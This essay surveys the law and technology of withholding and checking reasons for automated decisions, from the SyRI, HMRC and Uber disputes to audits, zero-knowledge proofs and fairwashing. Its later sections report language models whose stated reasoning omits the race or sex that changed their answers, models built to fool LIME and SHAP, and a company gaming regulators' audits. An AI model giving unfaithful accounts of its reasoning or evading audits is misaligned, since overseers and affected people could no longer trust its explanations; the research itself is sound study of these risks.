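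Checking the inputs would not have told Loomis whether COMPAS weighed them sensibly. The CJEU's approach would have addressed this by giving the secret method to a court, but the judges in *Loomis* did not know how COMPAS weighed the inputs either. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the court turned it down.

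## What happens when reasons are withheld for security, policing or fraud control?

Police forces, tax offices, banks and online platforms sometimes refuse to explain a decision, saying the explanation would help criminals. The law in the EU, the UK and the US often allows this, but usually only if disclosure would do real harm. In three well-documented disputes, over Dutch welfare checks, British tax relief and Uber drivers, the body that wanted secrecy claimed such harm but did not convince the judges, and it lost the case.

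### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Suppose the lender's fraud software flags an application because three other people applied from the same phone that week. Telling the applicant why might warn a gang that someone is investigating it, and its members could then move their money. The gang could also use a different phone for each application. If the lender had acted on a tip from a former member, giving the exact reason might expose that person.

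These risks last for different lengths of time. Warning a suspect does little harm once the police have made their arrests, but a detection method needs protection for as long as the lender relies on it, and an informant may be in danger for years. A lender may therefore be right to withhold its reasons at first but not several months later.

The flag may also be wrong. The four applicants could be relatives who share a phone, which the applicant could easily explain if asked. People are often best placed to spot such errors because they know their own circumstances, but they can't do so if they never learn what counted against them.

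In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency screens 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its software flags 800 of the fraudulent claims and 2,000 honest ones. If the agency published every warning sign, 200 of the 800 flagged fraudsters might learn to avoid detection. If it instead told each flagged person which facts about them had raised concern, 1,000 of the 2,000 honest claimants might clear up the mistake before they lost any money. Individual explanations reveal much less than a published list because each person learns only about their own file. They still carry some risk, because an organised group can submit many claims and compare the answers.

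The agency could therefore have a good case for hiding its full list of warning signs but a poor case for refusing to give any reasons. The strength of the case for hiding the list depends on how easily people can change what the software measures, as the Kenyan experiment on gaming showed.

### Where the law allows silence

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, organisations may make fully automated decisions with serious effects only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents, as Rijo (2026) sets out in *Explaining automated decision-making*. Article 23 lets the EU or a member state restrict people's rights to information, access and protection from such decisions. The permitted grounds include national security, criminal investigations and taxation. An agency can restrict these rights only under a law that is necessary and proportionate and that sets out the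 limits of the restriction and the safeguards against abuse. A separate EU directive for the police allows similar limits on access.

The AI Act creates a public register of high-risk systems, but only the European Commission and certain national authorities can see the entries for systems used in policing, migration, asylum and border control. A traveller could not use the register to find out that a border agency had scored them. Other EU or national law can restrict the right to an explanation in Article 86, and the right does not cover systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply. According to the Act's recitals, systems that tax and customs authorities use in administrative proceedings should not count as law enforcement systems, so a model that selects tax returns for checks may fall outside the high-risk rules.

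Money-laundering law goes further and requires secrecy. A bank that suspects a customer must tell the authorities, and it generally may not tell the customer about the report. In the UK, an employee who reveals a report can go to prison for up to two years if the disclosure is likely to harm an investigation. US federal law also forbids banks from telling the people involved that a report was made. If a bank confuses an honest customer with a criminal of the same name, the customer may lose their account without learning why.

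Lawmakers have started to separate the bank's decision about a customer from any report it makes to the authorities. From July 2027, an EU regulation will require meaningful human involvement when an automated process leads a bank to turn a customer away. The customer will be able to ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, but not to learn about any report. UK rules that took effect in April 2026 require a bank to give 90 days' notice and a specific explanation before ending a new customer's contract, with exceptions for suspected crime.

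UK data protection law lets organisations withhold personal data if disclosure would be likely to harm crime prevention or tax collection. A specific exemption for risk scores also lets tax and benefit authorities withhold how they have classified people, to the extent that disclosure would stop the system from working effectively. Since February 2026, as Rijo notes, the UK has permitted most significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards, whereas the GDPR prohibits them with some exceptions.

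California's rules on automated decisions, whose main duties start in January 2027, will give consumers a right to learn how a business used automated technology to make a significant decision about them. The business can leave out information that would weaken its ability to detect security incidents, resist fraud or keep people physically safe, but it still has to explain the rest. The federal Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold law enforcement techniques if disclosure could reasonably be expected to help people get round the law.

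Most of these rules depend on a prediction about what people would do with the information, and the cases differ in how thoroughly anyone tested it.

### SyRI and the Dutch neighbourhoods

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) was a Dutch government system for finding people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. It linked records from municipalities, the tax office, benefit agencies and other bodies. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts and health insurance.

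A processing agency replaced names with codes, and software compared the records with a risk model. The model gave points for each warning sign, more for rarer ones, and flagged anyone who scored above a fixed threshold. Government analysts then reviewed the flagged people's decoded records and decided whom to report for investigation. A report could stay in a register for two years, but nobody had to tell the person it concerned, who would find out only by asking or if an investigator contacted them.

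A group of civil society organisations and two writers sued the Dutch state over SyRI, and a trade union joined them. The state refused to reveal the risk model or the warning signs because citizens could then adjust their conduct. It said that SyRI was a simple decision tree that looked for discrepancies between existing records and did not learn from data by itself. The Hague District Court said in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that it could not assess this description, because the state had given it neither the model nor any other information it could verify.

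The court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life, although it agreed that fraud was a serious problem. Nobody disputed the state's figures of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. But someone who did not know the warning signs could hardly defend themselves against a report. Nobody could check whether the model had linked fraud to low income or an immigrant background, either. This was a particular concern because the government had used SyRI only in what it considered problem districts. The analysts' review did not solve this, since their criteria were also secret.

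Human Rights Watch (2020) wrote that the court was not persuaded the authorities had to hide how the model worked. This is a fair reading, but the court did not find that disclosure would be harmless. The state gave it no basis for judging how many people would change their behaviour if they knew how the model worked, or how they would change it.

Revealing some warning signs was probably more dangerous than revealing others. An earlier Dutch project compared benefit claimants' water use with what they had said about their living situation. Someone who claimed to live alone at an empty address could have beaten that check by leaving a tap running. But the government had publicly given other examples, such as savings in an account that the tax office knew about and the benefits office did not. Hiding that account would mean deceiving the tax office as well.

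It was also unclear whether SyRI was an effective control that secrecy could protect. The claimants argued that SyRI projects had produced no results, and the court answered only that the state did not have to prove effectiveness in advance. The court left room for some secrecy, saying that other legal safeguards might have made up for the lack of insight into the model, but the SyRI law provided only general supervision by the data protection authority after the event. The government did not appeal.

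### A British tax office that would not say yes or no

Tom Elsbury runs a business that helps companies claim tax relief for research and development. Some of his contacts had received letters from HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, with American spellings and arguments that did not fit the facts of the claim. Elsbury suspected that a language model had written them. In December 2023 he asked HMRC how the team that checked these claims used language models and how it protected companies' confidential information.

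HMRC replied that it held the information but would not release it because disclosure would harm tax collection, and it maintained this position after an internal review. While the ICO was investigating Elsbury's complaint, HMRC changed its position and refused to confirm or deny that it held the information.

The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) supported HMRC and made a fuller argument for secrecy than the Dutch government had. If HMRC confirmed it held the information, fraudsters might look for ways to avoid detection. If HMRC denied it, they might conclude that no such checks existed. The ICO called the uncertainty a powerful deterrent, since it made it harder for fraudsters to judge their chances of avoiding detection. HMRC had given further reasons in confidence, and the ICO accepted that harm was more likely than not.

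Elsbury appealed and won in August 2025. In *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025), the First-tier Tribunal applied the usual test for this exemption, which requires that disclosure be sufficiently likely to cause real harm to tax collection and that the public interest in secrecy outweigh the public interest in openness. The tribunal found that HMRC had supplied arguments but no evidence, and it described the risk of extra fraud as "unsubstantiated and unevidenced". It also thought it was too late for HMRC to refuse to confirm something it had already confirmed twice.

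The tribunal added that secrecy could cause harm. According to Elsbury, HMRC now challenged about 20% of claims, up from 2–5%, and annual claims had fallen from more than 80,000 to 66,000. The tribunal found it plausible that distrust had put off honest companies as well as fraudsters. This evidence is weaker than the outcome suggests, because Elsbury's business depends on such claims, the ICO did not attend the hearing to question him, and tougher checks could explain much of the fall. The tribunal put some of its reasoning about HMRC's confidential arguments in a closed annex.

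The order required HMRC to say whether it held each item and then either supply it or give proper grounds for refusing. It did not require HMRC to reveal its methods. HMRC replied that its research relief team did not use generative AI, which it had not approved for writing letters to taxpayers. *HMRC accused of ‘cover-up’ over staff’s unauthorised use of AI*, in Scottish Financial News, reports that people familiar with the matter disagreed, saying that individual caseworkers had used AI tools on claims in 2023 and that HMRC had disciplined a number of staff. HMRC repeated that humans open, manage and decide these enquiries.

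According to both accounts, HMRC had no official generative AI check for fraudsters to evade. Its only remaining argument was that a denial would encourage them, and it had offered no evidence for that. If the unnamed sources are right, HMRC's silence also kept the people affected from learning that companies' confidential research may have leaked.

### Uber's suspended drivers

Uber told a group of drivers that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 case summary, the drivers lost significant income and had no personal contact with the company. They went to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, to find out what they were accused of doing and how Uber had reached that conclusion.

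In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's argument that disclosing details of the fraud allegations would undermine the platform's security and expose trade secrets, according to Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* (2023). Uber also said that staff had reviewed the cases, which could have put them outside the GDPR's rule on fully automated decisions. A lower court had accepted that argument in 2021, but the Court of Appeal found the reviews merely symbolic, as Eurofound notes in *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

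Uber's security argument was narrower than a bank's reason for not warning a suspect. Uber had already blocked the drivers' accounts and told them that it suspected them, so secrecy could protect only the detection method. Uber could have described a suspicious trip without disclosing every signal its software checked for.

Uber did not immediately comply with the ruling. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to explain its decisions to dismiss two drivers, from the UK and Portugal, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. The figures come from *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by the drivers' union ADCU, which helped bring the case.

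A separate complaint, brought by 171 French drivers through a human rights organisation, led to a much larger penalty. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL, which worked on the case, explains that software temporarily blocked drivers it flagged for suspected fraud. It also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, sometimes permanently. No human took part in these decisions.

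The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. But it did not say how the fine was divided between this and the lack of human involvement, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Uber is appealing. It told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it had dropped the policies years ago (*Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions*, 2026). A spokesperson said that Uber's policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

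The fine is weaker evidence about secrecy than the 2023 judgment, because the regulator's main objection was that nobody checked the accounts flagged by the software before drivers lost their income. Uber could have met that objection by having an employee review each flagged account, which would not have revealed to fraudsters why the software flagged it. The review would have caught some mistakes, but only those visible in Uber's own records. A driver with an innocent explanation would still have needed to know the allegation to offer it.

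### Who a British benefits model wrongly flags

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used machine learning to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans against a first benefit payment. In February 2024 it compared how the model treated different groups of claimants. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained a partly redacted copy of the analysis through a freedom of information request, and the Guardian reported its contents that December.

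The analysis found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom the model wrongly selected for investigation, but DWP withheld which groups fared worse. A disabled claimant could learn that disability made a difference, but not whether the model was more or less likely to flag disabled people by mistake. DWP said this was to stop fraudsters gaming the system, and stressed that a human makes the final decision on each payment.

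The feared harm is possible. People can't change their age and DWP can check it, which weakens the case for secrecy, but a gang with a list of stolen identities could apply in the names of the people the model was least likely to flag. DWP did not publish an estimate of the harm's size, and the analysis was internal, so no judge had weighed the claim as the tribunal did in Elsbury's case. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, had already warned in 2023 that DWP had only a limited ability to test its models for unfair effects on protected groups.

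## What can still be told or checked when the full explanation stays secret?

A lender that keeps its model secret can still tell a refused applicant the main reasons, let a court or an auditor inspect the model, or publish a cryptographic proof that it used the same model for everyone. Giving reasons is the easiest of these, but an applicant who receives only a refusal and a reason cannot tell whether the reason is true.

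### The bouncer problem

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares this applicant to someone turned away from a nightclub. A bouncer who rejects people because of their skin colour won't admit it, because such discrimination is illegal, and will instead give a reason the person is likely to accept, such as their white shoes. The person can check that they are wearing white shoes, but can't check whether the bouncer turns away everyone else who wears them.

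Suppose the lender secretly counts age against applicants over 60. When it refuses one of them, it can invent a second model that ignores age but also refuses this applicant, and then explain that model instead. The explanation will be true of the invented model and fit the applicant's record. Such models are easy to find. Every model that ignores age has an opposite that reverses all its decisions, so exactly half of them refuse this applicant. If the lender uses a decision tree, it can make the second model by deleting the questions about age and keeping the branches the applicant would have followed.

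Exposing the lie therefore requires comparing the explanation with a second decision. If the bouncer lets in someone else with white shoes, the shoes were not the real reason. Two applicants who match in everything except age but get different decisions would be evidence against the lender. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that if a model's decisions depend on age, at least one such pair of possible applicants exists.

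Finding the pair can take many attempts. The researchers trained 30 small neural networks on the records of 1,000 German bank customers, then replaced some details of test customers with those of other customers. Changing employment, age, foreign status, and sex and marital status together altered 4.25% of the predictions, while changing only sex and marital status altered 0.27%. The researchers estimated that a user would have to test 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident of finding a conflict. Calculating from the percentages seems to give about a third fewer, but that is still far more than one applicant could submit. A lender can also block anyone who sends too many queries.

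Failing to find a conflicting pair doesn't prove that the lender is honest. The test also misses proxies. If the model uses postcodes in place of ethnicity, changing only the applicant's ethnicity will not change the decision.

This doesn't show that false explanations are common. It applies to someone who can only submit records and read the replies, whereas a court can order the lender to hand over its model. Heavy discrimination is also easier to detect than slight discrimination, because more pairs conflict.

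*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) finds that an auditor or a group of users who collect decisions and explanations and check them for contradictions may need a very large number of queries, particularly when the model has many inputs. The number depends largely on how wide a range of cases each explanation covers, since two explanations can contradict each other only on cases they both cover.

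*XAudit* (2022) reports more encouraging results. In its experiments, explanations substantially reduced the average number of queries an auditor needed, although in theory the benefit varied greatly between types of explanation. But it did not study incorrect explanations, leaving them to future research. Explanations can therefore speed up an audit if the auditor already has reason to believe them.

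### Partial reasons and levels of detail

The main remedies reveal different things and leave people relying on different parties.

| Remedy | Who sees what | What it can establish | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial reasons | The applicant sees their own data and the main reasons | Whether the lender has its facts right | That the stated reasons are the real ones |
| Closed review | A judge, regulator or cleared lawyer sees the disputed material | Whether the decision and the secrecy are justified | The reviewer's skill and independence |
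| Audit of outputs | An auditor sees answers to test cases | How the system treated those cases | That the lender treats customers the same way |
| Audit with inside access | An auditor sees the model, its data and records of its development | How the model works and where faults come from | The auditor, and that the lender supplied the real model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Anyone can see the proof, but only the lender sees the model | One precise mathematical statement | That the statement is the right one and the data are sound |

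Partial reasons are useful even if the applicant can't verify them, because they can reveal a mistake in the file, such as a missed payment that was someone else's. A court can also compare a written reason with the model later.

The lender can give more detail to people it has more reason to trust. In *Navigating the Trade-Off Between Explainability and Privacy*, Schmidt, Pietsch and colleagues designed three levels of explanation for a model that predicts when a factory's cutting tools will wear out. The machine builder wanted to protect its training data, while the factory needed to know how far to rely on a prediction. The least detailed display showed whether the factory's measurements fell within the range of the training data. The next used three colours to show how closely the measurements matched that data, and the most detailed plotted every training point.

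A lender could similarly tell an applicant that the training data included incomes like theirs, give its loan officers a rough measure of similarity, and show the records only to a regulator. But a person with limited access can sometimes work out the withheld information. Schmidt and colleagues note that someone who kept submitting different measurements could use the three colours to gradually map the training data, and they suggest limiting the number of requests.

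In the factory project, the machine builder also used homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read. The factory sent encrypted measurements, and the builder ran the model on them without seeing their values. The encryption makes explanations harder to produce because it slows every calculation and does not directly support many operations that explanation methods use.

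A different technique lets an applicant find a counterfactual without revealing their own record to the lender. In *What If, But Privately* (Meel, Nomeir and colleagues, 2025), the applicant retrieves the nearest accepted record from a database. This protects the applicant, but it can expose real customers if the accepted records belong to them.

### Letting someone else look

When a company claims secrecy, EU data protection law requires a closed review. The reviewer can uncover a false explanation by comparing it with the model, but only if the reviewer understands the model, which is why the Vienna court in CK's case appointed an expert.

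A reviewer who hears only one side may also accept unsupported claims. The ICO found HMRC's confidential arguments about fraud convincing, but the tribunal that later heard Elsbury's appeal found no evidence for them.

A representative with security clearance can examine the secret material on the affected person's behalf. In some British national security cases, a lawyer called a special advocate does this and argues for the person. After seeing the material, the advocate generally cannot discuss the case with that person without permission. In a 2009 case about detained terrorism suspects, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the suspects had to know enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions.

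In the earlier example of four applications from one phone, a special advocate could question whether a shared phone is good evidence of fraud, but would not know that the applicants were relatives. The lender would have to tell the applicants at least that its concern was about the device they used.

A court usually reviews one decision, but a regulator can examine thousands and find patterns that don't show up in a single case. The regulator could check whether a benefits model wrongly flags disabled people more often than other people, without publishing the signs the model looks for. To do this reliably, it needs the kind of access auditors have been asking for.

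### Why auditors want to see inside

An auditor with black-box access can only submit inputs and read the outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports that most publicly known outside audits that AI companies had voluntarily allowed by then were of this kind.

They argue that these audits miss too much. Nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs, so rare failures go unnoticed. A system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. If the auditor finds a fault, the outputs reveal little about its cause, so the fault is harder to fix.

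With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the numbers inside the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. An auditor who sees only outputs has to keep trying examples, but one with white-box access can test whether the chatbot's internal numbers contain any trace of the user's politics. Finding no trace would be much stronger evidence than output tests that the chatbot is not adapting to the user's politics. An auditor could similarly test whether a lender's model had inferred applicants' ethnicity from their postcodes. The methods for reading a model's internal numbers are still imperfect, however.

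Auditors also benefit from what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, which includes the training data, the code and the results of the company's own tests. For example, the lender's training data might show that it had lent to very few people from one group.

Giving auditors this access makes leaks more likely, but companies can reduce the risk. A company can let auditors run analyses remotely without copying the model, or give them a mock model for developing tests, which the company then runs on the real one. Remote access needs some limits because certain results would let an auditor reconstruct the model. The company can also host auditors in a secure room on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, and financial auditors work under confidentiality contracts and conflict-of-interest rules. Casper and colleagues suggest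 that a company's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire them.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) agrees that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit but emphasises its advantages. Black-box access carries less risk than deeper access and works for any type of model. The results are also supposed to reflect how the system behaves in practice, but that assumption fails if the company can recognise the auditor.

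*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) takes an example from a 2025 Reuters investigation of Meta. Japanese regulators were using Meta's public advertising library to look for scam advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams it found. This made the library look cleaner, and Meta avoided the cost of checking all its advertisers.

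A company may need to change very few answers to pass a fairness audit. Suppose an auditor sends a lender 400 applications, 200 from men and 200 from women, and the gap in approval rates exceeds the permitted limit by one percentage point. The lender could bring the gap within the limit by changing two answers. Among the 400, the auditor could include 20 applications from ordinary customers whose real outcomes are already known. Even if the lender can't recognise these, Godinot and colleagues' formula gives only about a 10% chance that they will expose the changes.

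Godinot and colleagues propose making the lender answer far more applications than the auditor will check and commit to its answers in advance. The auditor then retrieves some of the answers through encrypted requests, so the lender cannot tell which ones were retrieved. To be confident of passing, the lender would have to falsify many more answers, making the auditor more likely to catch one. The lender does not have to change or reveal its model. But the auditor still needs some real customers' outcomes for comparison, because the lender could give false answers throughout.

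### Proving a claim about a secret model

A zero-knowledge proof can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a common illustration, a red ball and a green ball look identical to a colour-blind person, who hides them, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. A friend who sees colour can always say whether they were swapped. Someone guessing would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts, so after 20 correct answers the colour-blind person is convinced that the balls differ, without learning which is red.

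A lender would first publish a commitment to its model, which is a short string of characters calculated from the model's weights (its internal numbers) and a random number. The string does not reveal the weights, but the lender cannot later find different weights that match it.

With each decision, the lender then sends a proof that the committed model produced the result from the applicant's record. Applicants who check their proofs against the same published string know that the lender used the same model for all of them, even though they never see it.

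The lender can also prove that the model has a certain property, such as a form of individual fairness. In Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' *FairProof* (2024), each applicant receives a certificate containing a number, ε. The certificate guarantees that, regardless of sex or another chosen characteristic, the model would give the same decision to anyone whose other details are within a distance ε of the applicant's.

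To calculate ε for a refused man, the lender measures how far his record is from the nearest approval, first with his sex recorded as male and then as female. ε is the smaller of the two distances. If the model would have approved a woman with the same details, no valid ε exists. FairProof reports a figure that may be slightly too low, because proving the exact distance would take much longer. The certificate does not rule out discrimination through proxies such as postcode, which FairProof treats as an ordinary detail.

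Group fairness is harder to prove because the obvious method is to run the model on thousands of records inside the proof. In *FairZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) estimate that an earlier system of this kind would need 343,000 seconds, nearly four days, for a network with 62,000 parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers). FairZK instead calculates an upper limit on the difference between two groups' approval rates, using only the model's weights and a few summary figures, such as each group's average income and how far individuals differ from it. The true difference may be well below this limit, and the guarantee depends on the summary figures being right for the lender's applicants, which national census figures might not be.

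An explanation can come with a proof too. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues' *ExpProof* (2025) adds one to LIME, which explains a decision by testing altered copies of the applicant's record. The proof shows that the committed model made the decision and that the lender ran LIME correctly on the same model. This prevents the trick in the bouncer problem, because an explanation of an invented model would fail the check. The lender could also try to choose altered copies that make the explanation look harmless, so ExpProof selects them using random numbers from both the lender and the applicant.

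These proofs have become practical for much larger models, partly because researchers have found ways to check a result without repeating the whole calculation. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes PANDA, which does the computationally heavy searching outside the proof and then proves only that the result meets a short list of conditions.

| System | What it proves | Size of model | Time to produce a proof |
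|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | Similar people get the same decision whatever their sex | About 130 parameters | 1.2 minutes on average for German credit records |
| ExpProof | The lender calculated a LIME explanation correctly | Two layers of 16 units | Up to 1.5 minutes |
| FairZK | The gap between two groups is below a limit | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |
| PANDA | Small changes to a record do not alter the decision | 2.9 million parameters | 5 minutes |

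Checking a proof is much faster than generating one. It takes at most 0.12 seconds for a standard ExpProof explanation and 10 seconds for PANDA's largest model. Proofs about large language models are still slow to generate. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that needs 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters produced a single answer.

A valid proof can still mislead. The lender could train a biased model whose LIME explanations hide the bias, and ExpProof would confirm that those explanations were calculated correctly. Yadav and colleagues point out that preventing this would require a proof of how the lender trained the model. Even that proof would not show that the training data were sound, because the lender could truthfully prove that it had used records distorted by past loan officers' prejudice. None of these proofs shows that LIME describes the model well, or that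 the missed payments on an applicant's file are theirs.

A proof based on test data that the company knew in advance may not hold in use. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) certified a model as over 99% accurate when it scored below 30% on new data. They recommend fresh test data that is independent of the model and its training.

### Trusting an expert instead of understanding

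One objection to all closed checks is that people must trust an expert instead of understanding the decision themselves. A refused loan applicant who receives a valid mathematical proof knows that some statement about the model is true, but may not know why the lender refused them. Few people could check the proof themselves, and someone who can't follow the reasons for a decision will find it hard to challenge.

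Defenders of closed checks can reply that an ordinary explanation requires trust too. Without a check, the applicant has to believe the lender, which has an interest in making the refusal look reasonable. An independent auditor or a public proof system shifts that trust to people with less reason to lie. The applicant can also get both an explanation and a check, since ExpProof provides a readable explanation along with a proof.

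The case for checking a lender's model while keeping the full explanation secret is convincing only if the lender still gives applicants reasons for its decisions. An auditor can establish that the model treats missed payments consistently, but only the applicant is likely to know that one of those payments was someone else's, and they need to be told that missed payments counted against them to notice the error.

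Cryptography cannot always replace an expert's judgement. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) consider an employer who wants proof that a worker's medical records support the conclusion "fit to work at heights", without seeing the records. Whether the records support that conclusion depends on a doctor's judgement. Chiesa and colleagues prove that, in general, no zero-knowledge proof can cover claims that depend on an outside judgement or experiment.

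Roughly, someone could invent a set of records, pretend the doctor had approved them, and send the employer the same messages an honest person would. The employer could catch the cheat only by asking the doctor about those exact records, which would mean learning what they contain. The theorem treats the outside answers as random, so it doesn't rule out such proofs in every case.

If the doctor digitally signs each judgement, a zero-knowledge proof can show that the doctor signed a favourable judgement about the worker's records without revealing what is in them. The employer and the worker still have to trust the doctor, who sees the records, to sign only genuine judgements and to keep the signing key safe.

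## Do explanations expose bias or hide it?

Explanations can expose bias or hide it. The reasons given for refusals sometimes reveal unequal treatment that doesn't show up in approval rates. But a model can treat people differently because of their sex or ethnicity while its explanations mention neither. A company may hide the bias on purpose, a language model's stated reasoning may leave out what changed its answer, or an explanation method may describe the model's decisions less accurately for some groups than for others.

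### A bias that appeared only in the reasons

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, tested four small open-weight language models as mortgage underwriters. They started from real applications that US lenders had refused, all from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents, and showed each one to the models in two versions. The second version kept the applicant's income, debts and loan, and replaced only the neighbourhood's relative income and share of minority residents with those of a mostly White area with a similar income in the same metropolitan area. This gave 8,373 pairs. A model that refused an application had to choose its reasons from the nine standard ones that US mortgage lenders report.

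One of the models, Mistral-7B, refused the two versions at almost the same rate, so a check of approvals would have found very little, but its reasons differed. Among New York applications from Hispanic areas that it refused in both versions, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the original and 2.56 for the version with the White neighbourhood. It chose "other", which an applicant can't correct or dispute, for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the altered versions. In California, it cited poor collateral for 44.7% of the applications from Hispanic areas and 33.6% of their counterparts, although the size of the loan relative to the property's value was the same in both.

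The test may exaggerate the effect. The applications had no credit scores or savings, which could have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood, and lenders are more likely to use larger models than those tested. Finding the pattern took thousands of paired refusals, and nobody could have seen it in a single letter.

Telling the models to be fair sometimes made their reasons less useful. When told not to discriminate, another model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave applicants from minority areas fewer specific reasons and chose "other" more often. For Black areas in Illinois, the gap in its use of "other" grew from 15 to 26 percentage points.

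### Giving a biased model innocent explanations

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) coined the title term to mean creating a false impression that a model respects ethical values. In the bouncer problem, a lender invents a harmless model to explain one refusal. *Fairwashing* showed that a company can do much the same when a whole group demands an explanation.

Their program searches for short rule lists that imitate the model but look fairer. It looks for the lowest value of

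(1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λ*K*

where the error is the share of people for whom the list and the model disagree, the unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, and *K* is the number of rules. A higher β gives a fairer-looking list that matches the model less well, and λ keeps the list short. The program produces 50 candidates for each setting, and the company can pick the one it likes best.

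They tried this on US census records, with a model that predicted who had a high income. The model's rate of favourable predictions differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. One rule list matched the model's predictions for 90.8% of people but showed a gap of only 5.8 points. On criminal records from Florida, the best list showed a racial gap of 8 points, compared with the model's 17, but it matched only 74.8% of the model's predictions, which should make an auditor suspicious.

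An explanation with high fidelity can still hide a lot of bias if its few disagreements with the model all fall in one group. Suppose a lender's model approves 200 of 500 men and 135 of 500 women, a gap of 13 points. A rule list that approves 36 more women but otherwise makes the same decisions has a fidelity of 96.4% and a gap of only 5.8 points.

Individual explanations are easier still to manipulate. The researchers took 2,634 women in the census data who had received an unfavourable prediction and for whom the data on similar people showed a gap between the sexes. For every woman, the program found a rule list that gave the same prediction but showed no gap among similar people. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) later found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that such explanations can also fit people outside the original group, and even other models, and therefore expect fairwashing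 to be hard to detect.

A company can also change the model instead of the explanation method. LIME and SHAP rely on altered copies of a person's record, which often look nothing like real records. For example, LIME's random changes might produce an applicant with 1.7 missed payments. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) trained a detector to tell these copies from real records. Their model used only race or sex to decide about real people, but switched to a harmless input whenever the detector recognised a copy.

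Before the attack, LIME's explanation of one defendant's result correctly gave race a weight of −0.42 and everything else zero. After the attack, it gave race zero and the harmless input 0.42. The table shows how often the attack removed race or sex from first place in the explanation when the model used one harmless input.

| Data | Real basis of the decision | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
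| 6,172 Florida defendants | Race | 100% | 84% |
| 1,994 US communities | Racial make-up | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | Sex | 91% | 85% |

The model built to fool SHAP sometimes misclassified real people's records as altered copies, so it matched the original biased model's decisions only 75% to 91% of the time. The version built to fool LIME matched them every time. An attack designed for LIME failed against SHAP, so an auditor could run both. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) describes a defence that, like the attack, relies on detecting the difference between real and altered records. The defence reduced the attack's effect on several datasets.

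A zero-knowledge proof that the lender ran LIME correctly would not expose this trick, but a court or auditor with access to the code might find it, because the detector is part of the model. Researchers acted as the dishonest company in all of these experiments, so the results don't measure how often real companies do this.

### Reasoning that leaves out what mattered

Language models can give innocent-looking explanations even when nobody intends them to. Turpin and colleagues (2023) asked language models of the time about two people who differed in a characteristic such as race or age, using texts that didn't give enough information to answer. The models often chose the stereotypical answer, and their chains of thought justified it without mentioning the stereotype. Researchers still use these questions. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), for example,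 uses a set of 2,592.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, looked for the same problem in hiring. They gave models real résumés and changed only details that signalled race or sex, mainly the name. With simple instructions and a warning against bias, the models treated the candidates almost equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

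The researchers then searched the models' written reasoning for any mention of race or sex, using keywords and a second language model, and found none. They looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, because the reasoning of such models might reveal more about what influenced their decisions. For 63 résumés, changing the candidate's apparent race or sex had reversed the model's decision, but its reasoning acknowledged neither characteristic in any of these cases.

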